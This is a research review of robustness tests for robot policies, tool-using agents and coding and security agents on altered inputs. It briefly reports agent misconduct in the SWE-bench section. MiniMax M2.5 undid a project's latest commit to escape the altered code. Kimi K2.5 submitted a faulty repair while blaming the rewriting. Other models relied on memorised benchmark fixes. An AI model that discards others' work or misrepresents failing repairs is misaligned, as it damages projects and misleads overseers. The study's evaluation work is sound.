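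Developers can also fit a model to a suite without training on it. ΔWAM uses eight altered movements, a number chosen partly by comparing scores on LIBERO-Plus, so its results on a different suite are better evidence of its robustness. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus varies the same seven factors for two-armed robots. ΔWAM scored 79.3% overall there, ahead of the other models compared. Of its two weak points, layout scored 91.3%, far above its 58.4% on LIBERO-Plus, but camera scored only 19.1%. For π0.5, the score for new arm starts fell from 77.5% on LIBERO-Plus to 27.6%. A model's score for one factor on one benchmark is evidently a poor guide to its score for the same factor on another.

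### Cameras in places the robot had not seen

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models with the wrist camera blacked out so that they could not rely on it. A version of π0.5 trained with a fixed main camera solved 91.1% of standard LIBERO tasks but only 16.8% of those with a moved camera. Training on the altered camera scenes from LIBERO-Plus raised success with a moved camera to 74.7% but lowered success on the standard tasks to 78.7%.

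They then built better training data. They reset the simulator to moments from the original demonstrations and rendered each moment from both the usual camera and a moved one. The two pictures show the same physical situation, so the same movement is correct for both. Training on these pairs gave 79.8% with moved cameras. Adding a penalty whenever the model's two predictions differed gave 87.2%, with no loss on the standard test. Leaving out constants, the full training loss is

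loss = error on both views + λ × ‖v₁ − v₀‖²,

where v₀ and v₁ are the predictions from the usual and moved cameras and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty works only if both pictures in a pair call for the same movement. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that the penalty compared pictures of different situations, the score fell to 25.8%. The model was then learning to act the same way in situations that called for different movements.

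In the experiments so far, the training cameras covered the same range as the test cameras. Huang and colleagues next withheld parts of that range from training. The penalty still helped when the camera moved further around the scene, further away or through a larger turn than in training. It did not help with height. Models trained with the camera raised by 8 degrees did worse at 15 degrees with the penalty than without it. With the restricted training range, the penalty also lowered success with the usual camera.

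They ran a similar test on a real arm, with three tasks: putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop and lifting headphones off a stand. Three cameras recorded each demonstration at once, which gave matching views without a simulator. The models then worked with a single camera, either in one of those three positions or in one of three new ones:

| Training | Familiar camera positions | New camera positions |
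|---|---|---|
| Several views | 80 of 90 | 48 of 90 |
| Several views plus the penalty | 79 of 90 | 67 of 90 |

Both methods look equally good on familiar positions and differ only on new ones. Even with the penalty, the robot failed 16 of 30 attempts with the headphones from new positions, often because the camera no longer had a clear view of the thin headband, a problem that better training can't fully fix.

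Other changes still lower performance on real robots. *ΔWAM* reports that when the tabletop background changed, π0.5's average progress on moving cooking ingredients fell from 0.73 to 0.10, while ΔWAM's fell only from 0.63 to 0.60. But on wiping a whiteboard, ΔWAM fell from 0.80 to 0.20 under the same change. These figures are rough because each condition had only three attempts.

The problem with changed instructions also appeared in an experiment on real robots. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught robots to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, then asked them to rotate the banana. π0.5 and another model, OTTER, were almost perfect on the two trained combinations and failed on the swapped ones. Each movement always came with the same object in the demonstrations, so nothing in them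 separated the two cues, as with the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun.

Tsagkas and colleagues designed a model that receives the object's name and the skill's name separately. It uses the object's name to locate the object in the picture and the skill's name to choose the movement. During training, they removed its general view of the scene half the time, which made it harder for the model to link a movement to an object's appearance. The model learned from the same demonstrations as the others and reliably carried out the swapped requests.

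## Tool-using agents after their tools are renamed

Like the robot models, many language-model agents learn from recorded demonstrations. These agents work entirely in text. The prompt describes the available commands, the model writes one, and the scaffold (the software around the model) runs it and returns the result. Agents trained to imitate successful runs often score much higher when tested with the same commands, but some lose much of that improvement when the commands are renamed.

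### Learning from recorded runs

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 attempt tasks in six environments, including ALFWorld (a household described in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They kept 1,866 runs, nearly all with the maximum reward, and trained Llama 2 models to reproduce the thoughts and commands in them. They also mixed ordinary conversations into the training data to preserve the models' general abilities, and called the resulting models AgentLM.

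A test on new ALFWorld tasks is a held-out test in the usual sense, because the tasks differ from those used in training. But agent researchers call it "held-in" because the environment was used in training, and they use "held-out" for environments absent from training.

The commands in a familiar environment are also familiar. If every recorded agent moves around by writing "go to", a model can get the same benchmark score by learning what the command does or by learning to write those words at that point in a run without using the description in the prompt.

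### The same tasks with new commands

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, separated the two by renaming the commands. (Trajectory-SFT is their term for this kind of imitation training.) A wrapper between the model and the environment puts the new names into everything the model reads and translates the model's commands back before passing them on. The tasks and the effects of the commands stay the same, but the model gets an error if it uses an old name.

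In TextCraft, for example, the agent makes items from the game Minecraft with three commands:

| Purpose | Original | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain an ingredient | get | take | z1 |
| See what the agent is carrying | inventory | bag | z2 |
| Make an item | craft | make | z3 |

Gu and colleagues trained four open models on runs from AgentGym, a collection of environments, and tested them before and after training. These are the scores of two of the models, including results from SciWorld, a science laboratory described in text:

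| Environment and model | Untrained: original | Synonyms | Symbols | Trained: original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| SciWorld, Gemma3-12B | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
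| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| WebShop, Gemma3-12B | 16.0 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 76.8 |

In SciWorld, training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points with the original tool names but by only 12 with synonyms. In WebShop, the gain was 76 points with the original names and 67 with synonyms. In ALFWorld, training raised the score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10.5 with synonyms.

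In the failed runs, trained models kept using the old tool names. In one ALFWorld run, a model wrote "go to desk 1" and got an error message with the correct command, "navigate to", but its next command was "go to drawer 1". When the tool names in SciWorld were replaced with synonyms, the trained Gemma3-4B used the old names an average of 13.2 times per task, compared with 0.15 times before training.

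### What the controls rule out

Meaningless names break a habit and also remove useful information. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with "func" and a number, and agents did slightly worse on one dataset and much worse on two others. Gu and colleagues replaced names with symbols, which removes even more information. They write that the descriptions of the commands are preserved, but their wrapper also replaces the old names where they appear as ordinary words, so the agent in TextCraft reads that it can "z1 an object" from "the z2". If a model's performance drops only with symbols, the model may have been making sensible use of what the names mean.

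Synonyms preserve nearly all of the information in the original command names. "Navigate to" is as clear as "go to", and several reviewers checked each replacement, though a few are awkward, such as "unseal" for "open". Before training, the models lost at most 1.5 points in ALFWorld and 6.5 in SciWorld when the commands were replaced with synonyms. After training, all four lost more, by 11 to 20 points in ALFWorld and 16 to 29 in SciWorld. Awkward wording would also make the tasks harder for the untrained models, so it can't explain the larger losses alone.

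This control works only if the untrained model's score is high enough to drop noticeably. Qwen3-8B scored just 10.8 in WebShop before training, so its stable score there is weaker evidence that the renamed tasks are no harder.

Gu and colleagues also tested the AgentLM models on AgentBench, another collection of environments, but without the original Llama 2 models for comparison. In AgentBench's version of WebShop, AgentLM-13B's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms, while GPT-3.5's rose from 46.0 to 56.4, but the two models differ in much more than imitation training. GPT-5-mini, another comparison model, scored 34.2 with synonyms and only 1.3 with symbols, so a model without this training can also score poorly with symbols.

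### Measuring reliance on the old names

A model might use an old name because it prefers it or because it can't work out the new one. Gu and colleagues therefore ran another test in which both names worked and the prompt listed both. They ran it twice, with the names in opposite orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever came first. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log[ (oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α) ] ),

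where K is the number of tasks, and oₖ and sₖ are the numbers of times the agent uses original names and synonyms in task k. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher value means that the agent favours the original names.

The formula takes a geometric mean so that a few long tasks don't dominate the result. Suppose an agent uses original names 20 times and no synonyms in one task. In another, it uses one synonym and no original names. The ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but their geometric mean is about 3.2.

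Training raised the value in SciWorld from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. In Wordle it stayed close to 1. Very high values depend heavily on α, so they are not literal ratios. For example, AgentLM-13B's value in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld was 15.5 with α = 1 and 29.8 with α = 0.5, which suggests that the model hardly used the synonyms.

The measure also fails to explain the largest drop. AgentLM-13B's value in WebShop was 1.00, even though its score there collapsed after the renaming. It may have used either name when both were available. But an agent that issued no valid commands would also get 1, since (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1, and the published results don't include the counts needed to tell these cases apart.

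Gu and colleagues suggest that models memorise command names when they have many commands to learn from few examples. The command counts for SciWorld (26) and WebShop (2) fit this explanation. By the same reasoning, a weather environment with 19 commands and only 311 training runs should be among the worst affected, but the trained models almost never used its old names.

Longer training doesn't reliably close the gap between scores with the original tool names and scores with new ones. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through Zeng and colleagues' recorded runs. In a database environment, early passes raised the score with the original names and lowered it with new ones, but later passes narrowed the gap. In a similar experiment with SciWorld, the gap remained throughout.

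### New names compared with new environments

A test in an unfamiliar environment changes the commands, places and goals all at once. Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, gave the same models this test and a narrower one that only reworded or reordered ALFWorld's list of actions. One model had learned from Agent-FLAN, a training set that includes ALFWorld runs. Another had learned from the team's own data, in which GPT-4o invented varied environments and wrote runs where the agent makes mistakes and corrects them. These are their success rates, in percent:

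| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, original | 22.4 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| ALFWorld, average of five rewordings | 21.2 | 30.9 | 49.3 |
| BabyAI | 45.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 7.8 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| PDDL | 10.0 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Jericho | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Rewording cut the Agent-FLAN model's score by more than half, with results ranging from 52.2% down to 1.5% depending on the wording. The published average for the rewordings, 36.9%, understates the drop because it includes the original score. The model still did better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on average, but in the four new environments it did no better or worse. In SciWorld, it looked for drawers and countertops from ALFWorld. The comparison is imperfect because Llama-3-8B-Instruct is not the Agent-FLAN model before imitation training, and its developer had already trained it extensively.

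AgentRefine is more robust on both kinds of test in this experiment, but the two can give different results. Zeng and colleagues found that AgentLM-70B performed about as well as GPT-3.5 in environments it hadn't been trained on, yet replacing two commands with synonyms in AgentBench's WebShop later cut its score from 50.2 to 2.3. An agent may be more likely to fall back on old habits in a familiar environment with renamed commands than in a new one. Success in new environments therefore doesn't show that an agent can handle renamed tools.

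Developers can change the training data. *Hammer* (2024) replaces function and parameter names with random strings during training, so that the model has to rely on their descriptions. Researchers have also renamed variables in code to test coding agents.

### Training with unreliable users and tools

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train agents with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and include in the training the tool failures and confusing user instructions that occur in real use. The agents handle tasks such as returning goods, changing flights and ordering food, with a language model playing the customer.

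During training, the language model that plays the customer also adds the noise. It makes the customer vague, inconsistent or long-winded without changing what the customer wants. It also alters some tool outputs, so the agent receives error messages, truncated data, misleading information or irrelevant details.

Training starts without noise. The team compares success on clean and noisy runs of the same tasks, and when the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the noise becomes more frequent and severe. At most half of the runs are noisy. To decide which behaviour to reinforce, the method compares each run only with others of its own kind:

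advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 24 of 32 clean runs succeed and 8 of 32 noisy runs do. A clean success then has an advantage of 0.58 and a noisy success has an advantage of 1.73. If the method pooled all the runs, both would have an advantage of 1, even though success is rarer under noise.

The noisy test comes from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for which many of the same researchers added noise to existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used two parts of it, based on τ²-Bench and VitaBench. Across the full set of benchmarks, 24 models lost an average of 20.8% of their accuracy. Tool noise reduced accuracy more than user noise did. On τ²-Bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% with noisy tools and to 72% with noisy users.

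Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with and without noise, using the same basic algorithm (GSPO). Averaged equally over the six service areas in the two benchmarks, their results were:

| Model and training | Clean score (%) | Noisy score (%) | Relative degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.3 | 14.9 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6 | 22.1 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, noisy training | 29.9 | 25.9 | 14 |
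| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 28.7 | 21.5 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9 | 27.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy training | 37.7 | 32.1 | 15 |

Clean training improved the noisy scores, but noise still eliminated about the same share of the models' successes as before. Noisy training reduced that share. It also slightly raised the clean scores in all six areas for both models, though the team reports no margins of error. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result for a much larger model. Adding noise to its training raised its score on noisy VitaBench tasks from 13.3% to 20.5%, and on clean ones from 28.6% to 29.3%.

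The noise-trained Qwen3-8B seems to have become better at completing tasks it had started. In one noisy task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model found both orders, then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The noise-trained model succeeded on 23 retail tasks that the untrained one failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model gathered all the information it needed but never took the decisive action.

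Adding more noise during training doesn't always improve performance. When Chen and colleagues made every training run noisy, Qwen3-8B scored 13.3% on noisy delivery tasks, compared with 11.8% without training and 21.5% with the mixed method. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a small model tolerated occasional tool failures during training but learned more slowly and scored lower when 10% of calls failed.

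It is still unknown whether the gains extend to other kinds of noise. Chen and colleagues did not leave any kind out of training and then test on it, and the noise in *AgentNoiseBench* closely matches their training noise. Both include vague and contradictory customers, failed calls, and truncated, misleading or excessive replies. The test also has customers who drift off topic, which the training list doesn't clearly cover, but the published scores aren't broken down by type of noise. Wang and colleagues used a different noise generator, tuned to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, but the test still mostly measures robustness to kinds of noise similar to those in training.

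The test tasks may also have been familiar to the agents. Chen and colleagues describe the training environments as synthetic in one place but elsewhere list τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the two test benchmarks, as the source of the training tasks. The models trained without noise apparently used the same tasks, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two methods, but it makes their scores a weaker guide to performance on new tasks. They did not test the agents with renamed tools.

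## Coding and security agents on rewritten programs

When an agent's task is to repair or analyse a program, a tester can rewrite the program itself as well as rename the agent's commands. A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behaviour, so for every input the new version returns the same result or error and has the same effects on files and other systems. For example, it could change "if the price is under 50, buy, otherwise wait" to "if the price is not under 50, wait, otherwise buy".

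These changes preserve a program's meaning, and they are easier to verify than a reworded maths problem because a tester can run both versions and compare the results. Two studies from 2026 tested agents on programs changed this way, one using small security puzzles and the other using large software projects.

### One puzzle, 24 versions

The security study is *Capture the Flags*, published in February by a team from Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program contains a deliberate weakness, and the player exploits it to recover a secret string, the flag. The team took 16 Python exercises from two public collections and generated 24 versions of each exercise, which together form a "challenge family".

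The versions come from three choices:

- names: keep the original names of variables, functions and classes, or replace them with unrelated programming terms or random strings in various languages
- insertions: add nothing, loops that never run, redundant conditions, unused functions, irrelevant comments, or some of all four
- obfuscation: leave the code readable, or pass it through a program that renames everything, removes the documentation, encrypts text and compresses the result

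That makes 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 combinations, including the original. The team tested nine models released between June and December 2025, four of them at two reasoning settings, for 13 configurations in all. Each configuration attempted each version five times, with three guesses at the flag and 200,000 tokens per attempt. Every percentage below therefore summarises 1,040 attempts:

| Insertion | Readable, original names | Readable, new names | Obfuscated, original names | Obfuscated, new names |
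|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 97.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Comments | 97.0 | 96.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Conditions | 95.1 | 91.0 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Functions | 94.3 | 89.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Loops | 88.5 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| All four | 64.0 | 55.7 | 24.7 | 24.2 |

The versions form a tree with the original program at the root. Each new version adds one change to its parent, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that change. Adding loops lowers success by 9.5 points in the original program, from 98.0% to 88.5%, and by 16.1 points in the renamed program, from 97.3% to 81.2%.

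The team concludes that renaming doesn't mislead models, and renaming alone lowered performance by only 0.7 points. But every insertion lowered performance more after renaming than before it, though the difference was negligible for comments. Clear names probably help an agent recognise inserted code as irrelevant, which would explain why renaming has little effect when nothing has been inserted.

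The four insertions lowered the score by a total of 17.1 points when tested separately, but by 34.0 points when combined. If each insertion removed the same share of successes whatever else was present, the combined score would be about 82% instead of 64.0%. Length is unlikely to be the main reason for the larger drop, because the team limited the insertions to keep the combined version about as long as the others. However, each insertion could also build on earlier ones, for example by placing an unused function inside a loop that never runs.

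Agents adapted to the combined version by searching more. Across all models, the number of commands rose from 4,440 on the original puzzles to 8,776 there. The search tool grep accounted for at most 26 of the commands on the original puzzles and 1,786 of those on the combined version. Renaming alone barely changed the total number of commands.

### Does obfuscation test the same skill?

The 28.4% success rate on obfuscated programs overstates how well agents handle obfuscation. Three of the 16 puzzles can be solved just by running the program, sometimes with some input, which obfuscation doesn't prevent. Nearly all the models solved all versions of these three. If agents always solved them, the overall rate implies that they solved only about 12% of the other 13 puzzles after obfuscation.

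Challenge families are meant to test whether an agent that solved the original challenge has the underlying skill, and the team writes that they are not meant to test new security skills. By that standard, obfuscation is a fair change, because the program's weakness and the way to exploit it stay the same. But the agent must first make the program readable again, which the original challenge did not require. The scrambled competition problems in the maths tests added a similar step.

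The failed attempts support the view that this extra step is the obstacle. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from running out of tokens and only 1.1% from three wrong guesses. In two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated puzzle, the model quickly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. One script worked, and the model then solved the puzzle fairly easily. The other had a syntax error, and the model tried several ineffective approaches before writing a correct script, by which time it had used most of its tokens.

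The low score therefore measures what agents can do within 200,000 tokens, a limit the team chose because the original puzzles needed far fewer. A larger budget might raise the score. Another useful control, which none of the 24 versions includes, would be to unpack the program for the agent and leave the other disguises in place. If success returned to nearly 97%, the rate for renamed programs, the need to unpack the program would explain almost all of the drop.

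The obfuscated puzzles also help show whether agents were submitting flags from memory, since the exercises are public and a model could have memorised them. The transformations change the programs but not the flags, so an agent that remembered a flag could submit it without reading any code. Agents failed many of the obfuscated versions, which suggests that they rarely did this.

### Why a safe edit can break a repository

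A capture-the-flag program may fit on a page or two, but coding agents usually work on a repository, which contains all the files of a software project. In the tasks of *SWE-bench* (2023), the source of SWE-bench Verified, the repository has 438,000 lines on average. The agent gets a description of a real problem, on average 195 words long, and must edit the code so that certain hidden tests begin to pass and others continue to pass.

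In August 2026, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, applied 14 transformations to such repositories. Nine rewrite existing code:

- swap the two branches of an if-else statement and reverse its condition
- split a condition of the form "A and B" into two nested conditions
- turn comparisons around, so that a < b becomes b > a
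- put "not not" in front of a condition
- write out one pass of a while loop separately
- replace a for loop with a longer equivalent
- swap the two sides of an addition, a multiplication or a similar operation
- rename variables used only inside one function
- split a piece of text into two parts that the program joins again

The other five insert code with no effect:

- a condition that is always true, wrapped around existing code
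- an error handler that passes every error on unchanged
- a block that never runs
- an unused variable containing a phrase from the problem description
- a method that does nothing, named after one in the description

The last two are decoys. An agent that searches the repository for a term from the description will find them along with the real code.

Earlier researchers had applied edits like these to single functions, where everything relevant is visible. In a repository, whether the same edit is safe may depend on code in another file. Swapping a and b in a + b is safe if both are numbers, but if they are text, "data" + "base" becomes "basedata", and Python code usually doesn't declare which type they are. The longer form of a for loop uses Python's built-in functions iter and next, so it may call the wrong function if the project has defined its own with one of those names. Even an unused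 variable can affect what a program does, because some programs inspect their own variables while they run.

Such cases are rare, but one altered repository can contain thousands of edits. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of being safe, 2,000 independent edits would have about an 86% chance of breaking something. Mahmud and colleagues therefore make an edit only where they can establish that it is safe. For example, they swap the sides of an addition only if an analysis program can infer suitable types for both.

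To check that the transformations preserved the programs' behavior, they applied each one wherever it fitted in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every altered repository before giving it to an agent. These checks are good evidence, although tests can't cover everything a program might do.

### A distribution over altered repositories

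A repository has far too many altered versions to test them all, so Mahmud and colleagues define a probability distribution over them and draw a sample. They wrote a small programming language for stating such distributions. The program used in the experiments builds one version as follows:

1. It picks three of the 14 transformations at random.
2. For each one, it picks a probability p between 0 and 1. It always includes the files that the original developers edited to fix the problem, and it includes every other source file with probability p.
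3. It applies the transformation to 70% of the suitable places in each included file.

The decoys have extra limits, including a maximum of about ten files per search term. Without limits, agents often noticed the strange code and restored the original repository.

For a single task, let p₀ be the probability that one run of the agent succeeds on the original repository, and p(V) the probability that it succeeds on an altered version V. The study estimates

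Δ = p₀ − E[p(V)], with V drawn from the distribution D.

This is the clean score minus the perturbed score for one task, and its value depends on D. Altering only the files that need repair would test whether the agent can read and edit awkward code, while altering only the other files would test whether it can still find the ones to repair. Mahmud and colleagues describe both designs but have not run them. Since their program picks changes without regard to their effect on the agent, the average drop is a lower bound on what an adversary could cause by choosing the worst versions.

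Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on each original repository and once on each of 20 altered versions, to separate the effect of the rewriting from run-to-run variation. The difference between the two success rates estimates Δ, and the variation among runs shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Running an agent just once per version may look careless, but it is the most efficient use of a fixed number of runs. Suppose there are R runs in total, with K runs on each version. Let σ² be the variance of the success probability from one version to another, and ν the average variance due to the agent's own randomness. The variance of the estimated perturbed score is

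(K × σ² + ν) / R,

which is lowest when K = 1. For instance, if half the versions have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.5, then σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.17. Twenty runs on twenty versions give a standard error of about 10 points, while five runs on each of four versions give about 14. The price is that a single run can't show whether a particular version was hard or the agent was unlucky.

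### Small drops and larger bills

The study covers 54 tasks: 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark meant to have longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved every task at least once, so there was room for performance to drop. Mahmud and colleagues tested four models, each in two scaffolds, on both benchmarks. These 16 configurations took 17,280 runs in total.

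The average score fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, by up to 6.7 points. Six of these drops were statistically significant, whereas about one significant result in 16 would be expected if there were no real effect. The team acknowledges that its method may make the intervals slightly too narrow, and a more conservative calculation would leave none of the drops significant. The intervals also apply only to these 54 tasks. As with the templates of school maths problems, more runs of the same tasks would not show whether the result holds for other tasks.

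The results for individual tasks are further evidence of a small general effect. Success fell in 142 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold, rose in 80 and stayed the same in the rest. If the rewriting had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

It is much harder to say which tasks are fragile. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop, each losing roughly 40 points on average. But with only 20 runs per condition, a task's score must change by about 25 points to stand out from noise, and only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold changed that much. Chance alone could produce about that many. One agent's score on one task rose by 55 points after the rewriting, and no task's score fell for all eight pairs of model and scaffold.

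The rewriting affected the agents' effort more consistently than their success rates. Mahmud and colleagues looked at successful runs separately so that long, failed runs wouldn't distort the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, these runs cost more in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. The agents were reading more text at each step. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose clearly in only one of the two scaffolds.

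Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception on SWE-bench Verified. In one scaffold, it took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten programs but wrote twice as much at each step, so its total cost still rose by 4%.

Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 runs closely, most of them chosen because something unusual had happened. In one, Opus searched for a term from the problem description and was misled by decoys containing it. In another, Kimi K2.5's faulty repair caused a test to fail, but the model attributed the failure to a piece of text that the rewriting had split, and submitted the repair anyway.

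In one run, MiniMax M2.5 checked the project's history, found that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and undid that change. The agent was then working on the original program, so any run like this makes the average drop look smaller. In a real project, an agent that discards a colleague's latest changes could do serious damage.

### The scaffold is part of what is tested

The two scaffolds differ greatly in complexity. Mini-SWE agent gives the model a command line and keeps one continuous record of the work. OpenCode offers more than ten tools and can pass parts of the task to other agents. These are the averages over the four models:

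| Scaffold and benchmark | Clean score (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE agent, SWE-bench Verified | 89.1 | 1.3 |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Verified | 81.2 | 1.7 |
| Mini-SWE agent, SWE-bench Pro | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Pro | 79.3 | 3.7 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the simpler scaffold is more robust. The evidence is weak on SWE-bench Verified, where the difference is only 0.4 points and most of OpenCode's drop comes from one model, Qwen 3.6-27B. It is stronger on SWE-bench Pro, where most of mini-SWE agent's drop comes from Opus and the other three models lose an average of only about 0.3 points.

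The models' robustness ranking changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the largest in OpenCode (5.2 points). On SWE-bench Pro, Opus lost 6.7 points in mini-SWE agent but had the smallest drop in OpenCode. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the drops are small and uncertain. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model robust in one scaffold will be robust in another.

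Clean scores depend on the scaffold too. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%. The scaffolds' developers may also have used different settings, such as how much the model reasons before acting, so the scaffolds may not account for the whole 22-point range. But that range is more than three times the largest drop that rewriting caused. A coding agent's robustness score should therefore be reported with the scaffold and settings as well as the model.

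### What models remember of SWE-bench

An agent can also score well on SWE-bench because its model was trained on the answers. The problems and their fixes come from popular public projects that model developers widely use as training data. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) found that models could name the files containing the fault from the problem description, without seeing the repository.

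OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports more direct evidence. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 rounds, trying different ways to draw out remembered details. All three reproduced the exact fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

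Memory of this kind can raise scores. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter that the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the project had added a parameter with that name. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 had solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such memories are. They revealed each problem description to a model piece by piece, and people judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet been given. Every model tested gave such details in more than 65% of the tasks and recalled the content of the fix or the tests in more than 18%. The first figure probably overstates memory of the benchmark because it includes naming the right file, which a model that knows a famous project well may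 be able to work out without having seen the fix.

The rewriting in Mahmud and colleagues' study would mostly fail to reveal memorisation. It doesn't change the names of files, classes or functions, so a remembered fix still works. A model that had memorised every answer could score almost as well on the rewritten programs as on the originals.

Flawed tests complicate the scores further. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken. By then, scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3%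 to 80.3% in eight months. Mahmud and colleagues avoided unsolvable tasks by choosing ones that Opus had solved, but this would not exclude tasks that Opus had solved from memory or tasks whose tests accept an incomplete repair.

### Newly collected problems

Collecting problems that arose after a model's training is a more direct way to detect memorised answers. *SWE-rebench* introduced an automated system for doing this, and its developers add new tasks every month. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks. According to Papernotes' summary, *SWE-rebench*, an older model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 39.7% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% of the new ones.

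This 18-point gap is far larger than any drop in Mahmud and colleagues' study, but it can't all be attributed to memory. As with the second ImageNet test, the new problems may be harder. Their difficulty also seems to vary from month to month. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.9% of the problems from January 2026, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, and 65.3% of those from February, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. The February set had only 57 problems, so chance differences in which problems were included could move a score by about 6 points in either direction.

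A model can't have memorised the fix for a new problem, but if the problem comes from an old, famous project, the model may still have memorised the project's files and functions.

### Renaming a whole repository

Chen and colleagues removed that familiarity with a wrapper like the one that renamed agents' commands. This one gives new names to the project's own files, classes and functions. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, and every other name containing "Query" would change in the same way. They also reworded the problem descriptions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the fault. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

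| Model | Original (%) | New names only (%) | All changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not tested | 42.3 |

The Gemini row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its 14.4-point drop cannot be compared directly with the others. For the other three models, renaming was the most harmful single change. Rewording the problem description made almost no difference to the two GPT models.

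Renaming hardly affected the security agents, probably because the programs they were tested on were small enough to read in full. In a large repository, an agent first has to find the relevant code, and familiar names help it do so. Chen and colleagues classified the actions of two models and found that more than 80% of the extra actions after renaming were for exploring the repository. In one task from the Django web framework, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same repair.

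Each kind of test therefore catches a different weakness. Imagine three agents with the same clean score and different reasons for their success, and suppose the new problems are no harder than the old ones. The expected results would be:

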